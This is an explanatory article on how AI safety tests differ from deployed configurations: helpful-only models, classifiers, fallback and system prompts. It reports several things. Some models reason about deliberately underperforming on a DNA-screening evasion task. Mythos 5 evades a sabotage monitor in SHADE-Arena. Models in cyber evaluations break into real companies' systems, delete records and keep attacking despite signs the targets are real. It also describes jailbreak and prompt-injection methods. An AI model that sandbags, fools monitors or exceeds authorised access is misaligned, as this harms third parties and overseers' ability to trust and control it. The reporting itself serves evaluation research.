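# When AI systems are evaluated under different safeguards than the ones deployed

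## What a safety configuration consists of

A safety configuration is the exact set of safeguards active around a given version of an AI model at a given time. A safeguard is any measure that makes the model less likely to cause harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, or restricting who may have an account. Testers often evaluate a model under a different configuration from the one its users get, so their results describe a different system.

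Two configurations of the same model can have very different safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the pair's tests and safeguards, presents them as two configurations of the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Fable 5 has extra filters. When they detect work in cybersecurity, biology or a few other areas, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again announced one model under two sets of safeguards.

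How dangerous a model is therefore depends on its safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack a model completes. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5. The filters had flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that a system which passes such work to Opus 4.8 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. That conclusion holds for users who do not try to get round the filters, but anyone who gets past them reaches Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement noted that the cyber evaluations charted there involved no attempts at evasion.

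### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a security engineer asks Fable 5 for working attack code against a known flaw in a browser.

Safety training acts first, since it is part of the model. The developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, so it may decline this one without any other safeguard. OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models safety training for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company kept this training separate from the training of its filters, so that the two would be less likely to fail together. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same safety training because they share their weights. When Anthropic reports testing Mythos 5 "with safeguards off", the model still has that training. Testing without it requires different weights. Developers use a helpful-only model, a version whose training to refuse harmful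 requests has been removed or left out. For part of its biology work, Anthropic used one that came from an earlier snapshot, a copy of the model saved at one point in training.

The model receives a system prompt before the engineer's words. This prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from an operator, a business that has built its own product on the model. OpenAI uses the system prompt to tell GPT-5.6 when to stop and ask for confirmation while it operates a computer. One reason it gives is that it can rewrite the policy quickly when a problem appears. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted on a weblog a Claude prompt from August that supplies facts about events after the model's training data ends. In both cases a few sentences change what the model does, but how reliably they do so depends on how well the model was trained to follow them.

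A classifier is a separate model or probe that reads requests, answers or internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes as it processes text) and flags or blocks harmful ones. Anthropic screens Fable 5's cyber traffic in two stages. A probe checks the activations on all traffic, then a language model trained as a classifier checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results are combined. OpenAI scans both prompts and answers. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if it is high-risk. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers can also pause an answer midway while a further check runs.

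The engineer may well have honest reasons for asking, but Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that fewer harmful requests get through if a request must look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The drawback is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

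A flagged request is either refused or sent to a weaker model, which is known as fallback. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and a notice naming that model. In the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but customers can turn fallback on. A benchmark score can depend on whether fallback was on during testing.

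Some safeguards depend on the account. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to staff. It may then monitor these accounts more closely, apply stricter blocking, or suspend them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Two people can therefore send identical requests on the same day and face different safeguards, and a tester with a new account will not face those triggered by a suspicious record.

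The access tier determines most of the safety configuration before the engineer sends a request. Under trusted access programmes, developers give vetted users a version of the model with some safeguards lifted. An engineer at a Glasswing partner would have sent the request to Mythos 5, where Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards.

### Weights and surroundings

Of these layers, only safety training is part of the model's weights, and changing it means training the model again. The others are system-level safeguards outside the weights. A developer can edit a prompt, shift a classifier's threshold, choose another fallback model or close an account without changing the model. Classifiers need their own training, but this can be quick. Anthropic had a new one ready for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the government pointed out a gap in the old ones. Classifiers that read activations depend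 more closely on the model. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

One of Fable 5's original safeguards was hard to separate from the model itself. Anthropic wanted to limit the use of Fable 5 for developing rival frontier models, and the first version of its system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said it would do so invisibly and without falling back to another model. The methods it named were prompt modification, steering vectors (adjustments to the activations while the model runs) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training that leaves most of the weights unchanged). A user or tester who triggered the safeguard would have been given an altered model under the same name, with no notice of the change. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers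 called it sabotage, and Anthropic replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model. Goldman (2026) reported the reversal on 10 June in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

### Why the layers differ by surface

A surface is a route by which people use a model, such as a chat app, an API or a coding tool. The layers vary between surfaces largely because the developer controls and knows different things on each. In its own app, the developer writes the system prompt, deals directly with the account holder and designs the screen. It can show users a notice about fallback or add protections for those it believes are under 18, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. On the API, the customer controls much of this and can, for example, adjust OpenAI's rules on when the model must ask for confirmation. One API account may also serve many people, so OpenAI lets customers attach an identifier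 to each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

Developers rely more on monitoring when a model is used inside their own company. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 in their daily work before its release, under automated monitoring, and the company acknowledges that it can monitor its own use far better than use by third parties. An employee, an API customer and a chat app user may all use the same model, but each uses it under a different safety configuration.

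### Three questions a test can ask

Testers may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold, and no single configuration suits all three.

The most suitable configuration for measuring capability is the least restricted one available, because a refusal counts as a failure and hides a skill that someone might still extract. Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Mythos 5 with safeguards off for this reason, and also because Glasswing partners have access to the model without them. In biology, it used the helpful-only snapshot for red-teaming, for trials of how much the model helps people, and for automated tests on known weapons. It used the final Mythos 5 for automated tests on novel weapons, where it judged that refusals would not lower the scores.

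To measure propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, a tester needs the final weights, with the prompts and tools that users will have. A helpful-only model is a poor guide to how often the released one will deceive a user or exceed its instructions, because the developer has changed the dispositions under study. Fallback complicates the measurement. Anthropic describes Fable 5's overall propensity as a mixture of the behaviour of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, in proportions that depend on the topic. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback, so on ordinary work the mixture is nearly all Mythos 5. On offensive cyber work it is mostly Opus 4.8. A tester can also measure the propensity of the model alone. OpenAI runs its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour is acceptable before those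 safeguards intervene.

Testers measure the strength of safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. Much of this work involves looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a system to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all requests in a domain, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer. Testers of AI agents also try prompt injection, in which they hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads during a task. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim. The rate depends on whether testers count by attempt or by scenario. If an attacker fails nine times at one scenario and succeeds on the tenth try, the rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

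These tests need the safeguards switched on, in a form as close as possible to what users will encounter. A tester can attack a single layer, but the result then applies only to that layer. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own jailbreak evaluation, which targets the model without the full set of production safeguards. For its launch charts, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. This isolates the effect of the classifiers, because with fallback on, Opus 4.8 would have made some of the measured progress.

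### Fewer safeguards, more safeguards, later safeguards

An AI system may be tested with fewer or more safeguards than the deployed version has. When the test used fewer, the most common error is to treat its result as what the public can obtain. For example, quoting Mythos 5's ExploitBench score as a fact about Fable 5 overstates what an ordinary user gets. A less obvious error is to lower the estimate on the assumption that the deployed safeguards work, which a capability test does not examine. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that some of the headline results depend on configurations that public APIs do not offer, and that this practice is common across the industry.

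A test with more safeguards than the deployment makes the system look safer than it is. Fable 5's near-total blocking of cyber tasks is almost no evidence of what a Glasswing partner can do with Mythos 5. It is even weaker evidence of what a thief could do with a copy of the weights, since system-level safeguards are not part of the weights. Anthropic thinks that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Understating a risk is generally more dangerous than overstating it, which may cause a delay or some needless filtering, because it leaves people exposed to a harm that nobody has measured.

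Safeguards can be removed in one domain and kept in another, so one configuration is not always stricter than another overall. Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would remove Fable 5's biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones, while Glasswing partners have the cyber safeguards lifted. Neither group has the laxer version overall, so evaluators have to match a test to a deployment one domain at a time.

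Safeguards also change after the test. Pre-release testing describes at best the configuration in force on launch day, and Fable 5's soon changed. The invisible safeguard was gone within two days. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. When service resumed on 1 July, Anthropic had added a classifier that targets that method but also flags harmless coding requests more often. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Tests from launch week therefore ran with fewer cyber safeguards than the July product and more biology safeguards than the August one. The successor, Fable 5.1, changed the safeguards again by allowing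 general users to search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version.

Also by August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5. Anthropic had defined the fallback as the most recent Opus model, so a new Opus release can change what people obtain from Fable 5 on blocked topics even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stay the same. The June conclusion that Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks holds only while Opus 4.8 is the model answering them.

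## Tests run with safeguards removed

Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities partly to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic matches its protections to capability levels, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. A model at CB-2 can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel ones. If refusals lowered a model's scores, Anthropic might place it at too low a level and release it with too little protection.

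Developers also have to plan for attackers who get past the filters, as Amazon's researchers did with some of Fable 5's, or who steal the weights. A thief could train the model to stop refusing, much as developers do when they make a helpful-only model.

### Retraining the model or switching off its filters

A developer can test a helpful-only model, whose weights differ from those users get, or the finished model with its classifiers off, which may still refuse depending on how the task looks. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of 61 plainly malicious requests in its coding tool, such as writing malware, and ran each ten times with no safeguards beyond the model's training and the tool's usual system prompt. The model refused 90.25% of the time. On 61 requests that were harmless or had legitimate security uses, it helped 99.64% of the time. Testing a finished model with its classifiers off is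 therefore a poor way to measure its skill at overtly criminal tasks, but a reasonable way to measure its skill at tasks that resemble ordinary security research. Anthropic's cyber benchmarks seem to be closer to ordinary security research, since a review of 500 transcripts from cyber tasks found no worrying sign that Mythos 5 was refusing or deliberately underperforming.

Outside testers sometimes get access to a model both with and without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed developers about such access. According to its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the access OpenAI gave outside evaluators of GPT-5 included the ordinary API with its filters on, an API with the filters disabled, and a helpful-only or base model with neither filters nor training against harmful answers. The longest continuous access lasted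 between two and three weeks. A tester with all three can in principle work out how much of the protection comes from training and how much from filters, although two or three weeks is a short time in which to do it.

### Biology on an earlier snapshot

Most of Anthropic's human-run biology and chemistry tests for Mythos 5 used the helpful-only snapshot from earlier in training. In one trial, seven chemists with PhDs planned a novel chemical agent with the model's help, while three others had only the internet. The model gave its users a significant advantage, which Anthropic rated as moderate overall. In another trial, five teams of three worked on a catastrophic biological scenario. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high help at most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also ran automated tests on the snapshot. In one, a set of virology questions with images,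 it scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221.

Anthropic did not directly compare this snapshot with the final Mythos 5, according to a footnote in the system card. The company expected the two to have broadly similar risk-relevant capabilities, and elsewhere in the card it calls the snapshot representative. That expectation is reasonable for two versions from the same training process, but no published measurement supports it.

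An unmeasured difference of this kind matters more when a model is close to a danger threshold, as Mythos 5 was. Anthropic concluded that it fell short of CB-2 but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Two of its main reasons were that the model rarely produced novel ideas and had poor strategic judgement, and much of the evidence for both came from people who had worked with the earlier snapshot. If later training improved either ability, the red-teaming would not have shown it.

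The strongest single piece of evidence on the other side came from a tabletop exercise with the final model. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, which suggests that the model made up for the missing specialist knowledge. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

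The task was defensive, so the finished model had no reason to refuse it. The automated tests for novel weapons likewise used harmless genetic sequences. Such tasks let a developer test the same weights it will release, but the developer must also assume that skill at protecting a crop, or at predicting how a gene-therapy virus assembles, is a good guide to skill at making a weapon.

### Cyber on the finished model

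In one of Anthropic's cyber tests with safeguards off, Mythos 5 received material on 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147 and had to develop a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program). It succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Mythos Preview, the previous model of its class, succeeded in 70.8%, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

The test also ran Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally confines a compromised page. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched the flaws in version 148. The 88.4% success rate therefore does not measure how often the model could take over an up-to-date browser.

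The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is more informative, because Opus 4.8 was Fable 5's fallback model at launch. That difference varies greatly with the task. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, so Opus 4.8 can evidently reach a known flaw nearly as well. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but failed to turn that into a full exploit, which Mythos 5 nearly always did. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that Fable 5's cyber classifiers were withholding very little.

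### Influence campaigns that the finished model refused

Anthropic directed a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to run two influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms. One aimed to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Each ran nine times, with three levels of obstruction from the platforms, and Anthropic scored the results against 70 criteria per scenario. The model met 67.1% of the criteria in the voting campaign and 46.8% in the other. Fully trained versions refused both campaigns "essentially from the first turn", so testing only those versions would have given Anthropic almost nothing to measure.

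Mythos 5 did worse here than the older Opus 4.8, whose helpful-only version met 73.3% and 55.1%. Anthropic attributed this to weaker management of the fake accounts, whose activity was easier to detect. It judged that both models would still need a lot of human direction and that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher of its two risk tiers. That tier requires a model to run such an operation end to end with less than 10% human oversight.

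Anthropic then rated the risk as low, citing the refusals of the fully trained models. Those refusals are relevant because the public gets the trained model. But a model that refuses a blunt request may still help someone who disguises the purpose or splits the campaign into innocent-looking pieces, and this evaluation was not designed to test this. The helpful-only scores describe what such a person would gain but don't measure how hard it would be to gain it.

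### Is the result an upper bound?

Safeguards cannot raise the best performance that anyone could get from the released weights. A test without safeguards measures that maximum only if the tested weights are as capable as the released ones, the model makes a full effort, and the testers draw out everything it can do. If any of these conditions fails, the score may be too low, and a skilled attacker who gets past the safeguards may do better than the test suggested.

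Helpful-only training does not always remove all inclination to refuse. For the influence campaigns, Anthropic described its helpful-only model as having "reduced harmlessness training" rather than no such training. Anthropic also looked for signs that models were holding back in the dangerous-capability tests. Mythos Preview graded 2,440 transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, or for reasoning that considered them. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only model's automated biology tests. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a set level.

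Eight of the nine came from the helpful-only model. In six, the model considered refusing in its reasoning before deciding to make a proper attempt. In the other two, the task was to design DNA fragments that would pass the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended not to try too hard to evade the screening. On this same test, it produced viable designs for only two of ten target pathogens, too few to meet even Anthropic's lower level of concern.

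Anthropic thinks the model's reluctance had little effect on its conclusions, and gives decent arguments for this. Designs that evade screening better tend to assemble less well, so models without this reluctance make similar compromises. The model was usually open about the weaknesses of its work, which would have alerted the experts in the red-teaming sessions. In a wider audit of about 1,450 investigations, the helpful-only version often acknowledged that it shouldn't cooperate with misuse and then cooperated anyway. Still, the count of eight transcripts out of 1,700 includes only the reluctance that the grader noticed. A model that underperformed without mentioning it in its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

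A test on an earlier snapshot gives an upper bound only if later training added no relevant ability. Mythos 5's biology results depend on this assumption. So do some of its outside cyber tests, because the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received early snapshots for them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, cautioned more generally that results in production might differ slightly from the published ones because of system updates, final parameters and the system prompt.

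Outside reviewers do not always distinguish a helpful-only version of a model from the released one. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final rounds of biological and chemical safety tests on the model version they released. It did not say this about Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Yet the entry for Anthropic also lists helpful-only variants among the company's methods. Both statements can be accurate if different tests used different versions, but a reader who saw only the first would assume that the tested and released models matched more closely than they did.

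**Elicitation** is the testers' term for drawing out what a model can do, and weak elicitation is probably the most common reason for a score to come out too low. The clearest numbers in the Mythos 5 card come from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent does an ordinary job along with a secret harmful one while a second model, the monitor, watches for anything suspicious. With the standard prompt and its reasoning visible to the monitor, Mythos 5 almost never finished the harmful job undetected. Anthropic then used an automated search to find a better prompt, which raised the rate to 9.2% with the same weights. Extra training on examples of successful sabotage helped less than the better prompt and made the model decline the harmful job more often.

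The card reports smaller shortfalls throughout. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test, telling the model to continue whenever it stopped early raised its average from 10.44 steps to 10.75. Anthropic had to revise some of Opus 4.8's biology scores because failed tool calls had slightly lowered them. On one long virology task, the helpful-only model scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable and below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Its answers were shorter and skipped steps that earn marks, and Anthropic did not believe that it had become less capable. UK AISI had Mythos 5 attack simulated company networks and expected that the model would have done better with a larger token budget.

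Human skill also affects the results. Chemistry testers with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic expects that better prompting and tools could fix some of the weaknesses its biologists reported, including invented citations and losing track of constraints over long sessions. Those weaknesses partly explain why the model looked less dangerous.

A score from a test without safeguards is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. It may still be far above what most people would achieve with the model, and so overestimate the likely harm, because few users are as skilled as the testers and real targets are better defended. UK AISI's simulated networks, for instance, had no human defenders.

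### The cross-tests of 2025

Relaxing safeguards for a test causes a different problem when people use the results to compare products. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Anthropic's models were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI (2025) reported that it and Anthropic had relaxed "some model-external safeguards" that would have interfered with the tests. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* described them as safety filters, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* as external safeguards. None of the three sources specifies which safeguards were relaxed, but all place them outside the models, which means the models' safety training was still active. OpenAI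 said its jailbreak tests focused on those trained-in safeguards.

This limits what the results show about the products. OpenAI's finding that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini is about safety training. A Claude user in 2025 also had whatever filters Anthropic ran in production, and these might have narrowed the gap, closed it or made no difference. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API, so the results do not cover Anthropic's own apps either.

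Some of the tests also favoured one developer's models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. To test whether models would obey their system prompt when a user pushed against it, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had written to exploit weaknesses in particular models, mostly OpenAI's own. Claude did very well, as would be expected when the attacks were designed for other models. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, but OpenAI had restricted tools, such as web browsing, that many users would have had.

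Neither company presented the exercise as a ranking. OpenAI warned against "sweeping claims", and Anthropic, as ETCentric quoted it, wanted to learn about "the most concerning actions that these models might try to take". Relaxing the filters suits that purpose because a filter that blocks a conversation early prevents testers from seeing what the model would have done next.

### When the test environment is not sealed

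A capable agent without its safeguards can do real damage if it gets out of the test. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models were an early version of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was working on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

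All four models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models. For the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies these safeguards as the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. It also states that those three models had their safety training and were not helpful-only versions. The evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so Anthropic was better protected than outside parties were.

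A misconfiguration in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, left the models with internet access, although the prompts said they were in a simulation without it. The prompts also set no limits on which systems the models could attack. Nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, and Anthropic acknowledged that doing so, or checking every route to the internet beforehand, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

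The consequences were real but limited. Opus 4.7 reached a company's database, which held several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records. Mythos 5 got into the systems of a security company unconnected to the exercise. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models went through a connection that should have been closed. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026)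 and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Anthropic's findings about missing safeguards cover only its own cases.

In July, Anthropic saw its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had changed its mind and thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This matters for any test that runs the finished model without classifiers, because safety training is then the only safeguard left if the isolation fails.

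Anthropic later tested whether the missing safeguards would have helped. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and the classifiers that stop dangerous actions in its coding tool would have blocked two of them. But the cyber classifiers react to the same work that a capture-the-flag challenge is meant to measure, so they would also have blocked the legitimate exercise and made the test nearly useless.

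Monitoring involves less of a sacrifice, because a monitor that cuts an agent off when it leaves the permitted systems need not lower its score on the task inside them. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it, like the model, accepted the model's repeated claim that everything was simulated.

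Sealing the environment makes a test less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. In a separate evaluation, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access with the cyber safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes that case from the misconfigured ones. Better network checks would not have prevented it, because the connection was intentional. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

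## How system prompts change safety results between the app and the API

A developer has to choose to test a model without its classifiers, but a model tested through the API often lacks the app's system prompt by default. Anthropic writes a system prompt for its chat app, claude.ai, while API customers write their own or use none. Someone building a tool to sort invoices, for example, doesn't need instructions on how to talk to a person in distress. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is easy to automate, so their results often describe the model without the instructions it gets in the app.

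### Instructions as a safeguard

Unlike a classifier, a system prompt cannot block an answer that breaks its rules. But it is quick to change, so a developer can use it to correct a specific fault before launch, and a faulty or unauthorised edit can quickly make the model less safe afterwards.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model gave specific advice on using illegal drugs when it judged that the person would take them regardless. The company changed the default prompt to tell the model to decline details such as doses, timing and combinations, while still giving information that could save a life. The change significantly improved the model's answers to single messages on claude.ai. Anthropic still wants to train future models to make this distinction.

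A system prompt can also correct an outdated fact. The claude.ai prompt tells the model to direct people with eating disorders to a working helpline instead of one that has closed. Anthropic warns that the model may still recommend the closed helpline when used through the API.

### Fable 5 with and without the prompt

Some of Anthropic's safety tests consist of a single message, while others are whole conversations in which a Claude model plays a user with a persona, aims and tactics that policy experts have written. A conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves well throughout. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way.

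| Test | Mythos 5, API: no prompt, no classifiers | Fable 5, API: no prompt, classifiers on | Fable 5, claude.ai: prompt and classifiers on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Appropriate conversations, suicide and self-harm | 54% (±14) | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Appropriate conversations, child safety | 89% (±5) | 88% (±5) | 96% (±3) |

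The Mythos 5 column gives results without any deployment safeguards, while Fable 5 ran with its classifiers and fallback active. The two scored almost the same through the API, as expected, because Fable 5's new classifiers target topics such as cybersecurity and biology rather than self-harm or child abuse. Almost all of the improvement on claude.ai therefore came from the system prompt rather than the classifiers.

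Anthropic did not run Mythos 5 with the claude.ai prompt because it has never offered that model in the app. Opus 4.8 is a partial substitute, since it lacks Fable 5's new classifiers. With the prompt, Opus 4.8's score rose from 61% to 85% in the self-harm conversations and from 89% to 96% in the child safety ones.

The difference on self-harm barely showed in single-message tests, where Fable 5 gave harmless responses 99.34% of the time without the system prompt and 99.95% with it. A long conversation gives the model many more chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough for the whole conversation to count as a failure. A developer who tested only single messages might have concluded that the prompt hardly mattered.

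Anthropic's reviewers described a range of faults, so the 58% does not mean that the model encouraged suicide in the other 42% of conversations. The model suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which clinicians dispute and which have not been shown to reduce the urge. It also introduced diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. More seriously, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, or supported a user's wish to avoid professional help.

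Anthropic updated the claude.ai prompt before release to address each of these faults. The 96% may therefore somewhat overstate the model's performance, since it was measured on problems the prompt's writers already knew about. The update made the suggested substitutes and unprompted diagnoses less common, but only partly reduced the support for avoiding help. It worked less well on the endorsement of self-harm as a coping method, and Anthropic is considering further training to address that.

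The prompt also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests. It prevented about 16 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests in the single-message tests, and added about five refusals per 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common each kind of request is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Most people would probably accept it for requests about self-harm, but an API customer running a medical reference service might not.

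### A model that did worse with the prompt

Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and smaller model, behaved appropriately in 92% (±3) of child safety conversations through the API and 85% (±4) on claude.ai. The two ranges meet at 89%, so the true drop may be smaller than seven points. In self-harm conversations, its score rose from 74% to 82%, so the system prompt did not make the model worse in every area.

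Anthropic does not comment on the reversal. One possible explanation is that a chat app's prompt covers more than safety, and some of the unrelated instructions may interfere with what the model learned in training. The prompt Anthropic publishes for Fable 5, for instance, includes information about the company's products. Whatever the cause, a good API result on one harm does not guarantee an equally good result in the app.

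On self-harm tests, successive models scored lower through the API but higher on claude.ai. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 74%, 61% and 58% through the API, and 82%, 85% and 96% on claude.ai. The API figures have wide margins of error, so the decline may be partly chance. If it is real, an API customer who moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Fable 5 without writing safety instructions gave distressed users a less careful model, while people using claude.ai got a more careful one.

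The prompt also helped later models. Anthropic reported that it improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and conversations. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic again found an improvement on claude.ai.

Anthropic runs some tests only with the system prompt or only without it. It tested Mythos 5 for demographic bias without the prompt. It tested Fable 5 for political even-handedness only with the prompt, which includes an instruction to treat different viewpoints even-handedly. The political result therefore applies to the app, and API customers cannot assume that it applies to their own products. Anthropic does have good reasons to test without a prompt. In a post on protecting users' well-being, it explained that it left the prompt out of its self-harm evaluations to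 get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies.

### Grok's API and web results

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, found almost no difference between its API and its web app. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated that August, gives the share of requests that the model answered when it should have refused. A user jailbreak is an attack in the user's message, and a system jailbreak is one in the system message.

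| Test | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests with a user jailbreak | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Harmful requests with a system jailbreak | 0.01 | not tested |

The comparison in these columns differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic's API column has no system prompt, but xAI's appears to include one, since the card attributes the model's refusals largely to a policy in the system prompt. The policy instructs Grok 4 to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm, and another instruction warns it about jailbreaks. xAI also ran input filters on both surfaces. One would expect similar results from surfaces with similar safeguards.

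According to xAI, the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers because the model reasons about it before replying. But the card gives no refusal rate without the policy, so a reader cannot tell how much of the near-perfect score depends on it. The card has no web result for system jailbreaks because web app users, unlike API customers, cannot write a system message and so cannot attempt this kind of attack.

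The API and web versions differed more when xAI removed the safeguards to measure dangerous knowledge. On a virology test, the API version answered 60% of questions correctly and the web version 71%. The gap may be due to chance, or the two versions may have differed in something besides their safeguards.

xAI's later cards divide the results in other ways. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the Grok 4 update, has a single column. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) compares the model with and without reasoning, as does xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) compares a single agent with several working together. For Grok 4.6, xAI says that the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. That identifies the weights, but people can use the same checkpoint with different prompts.

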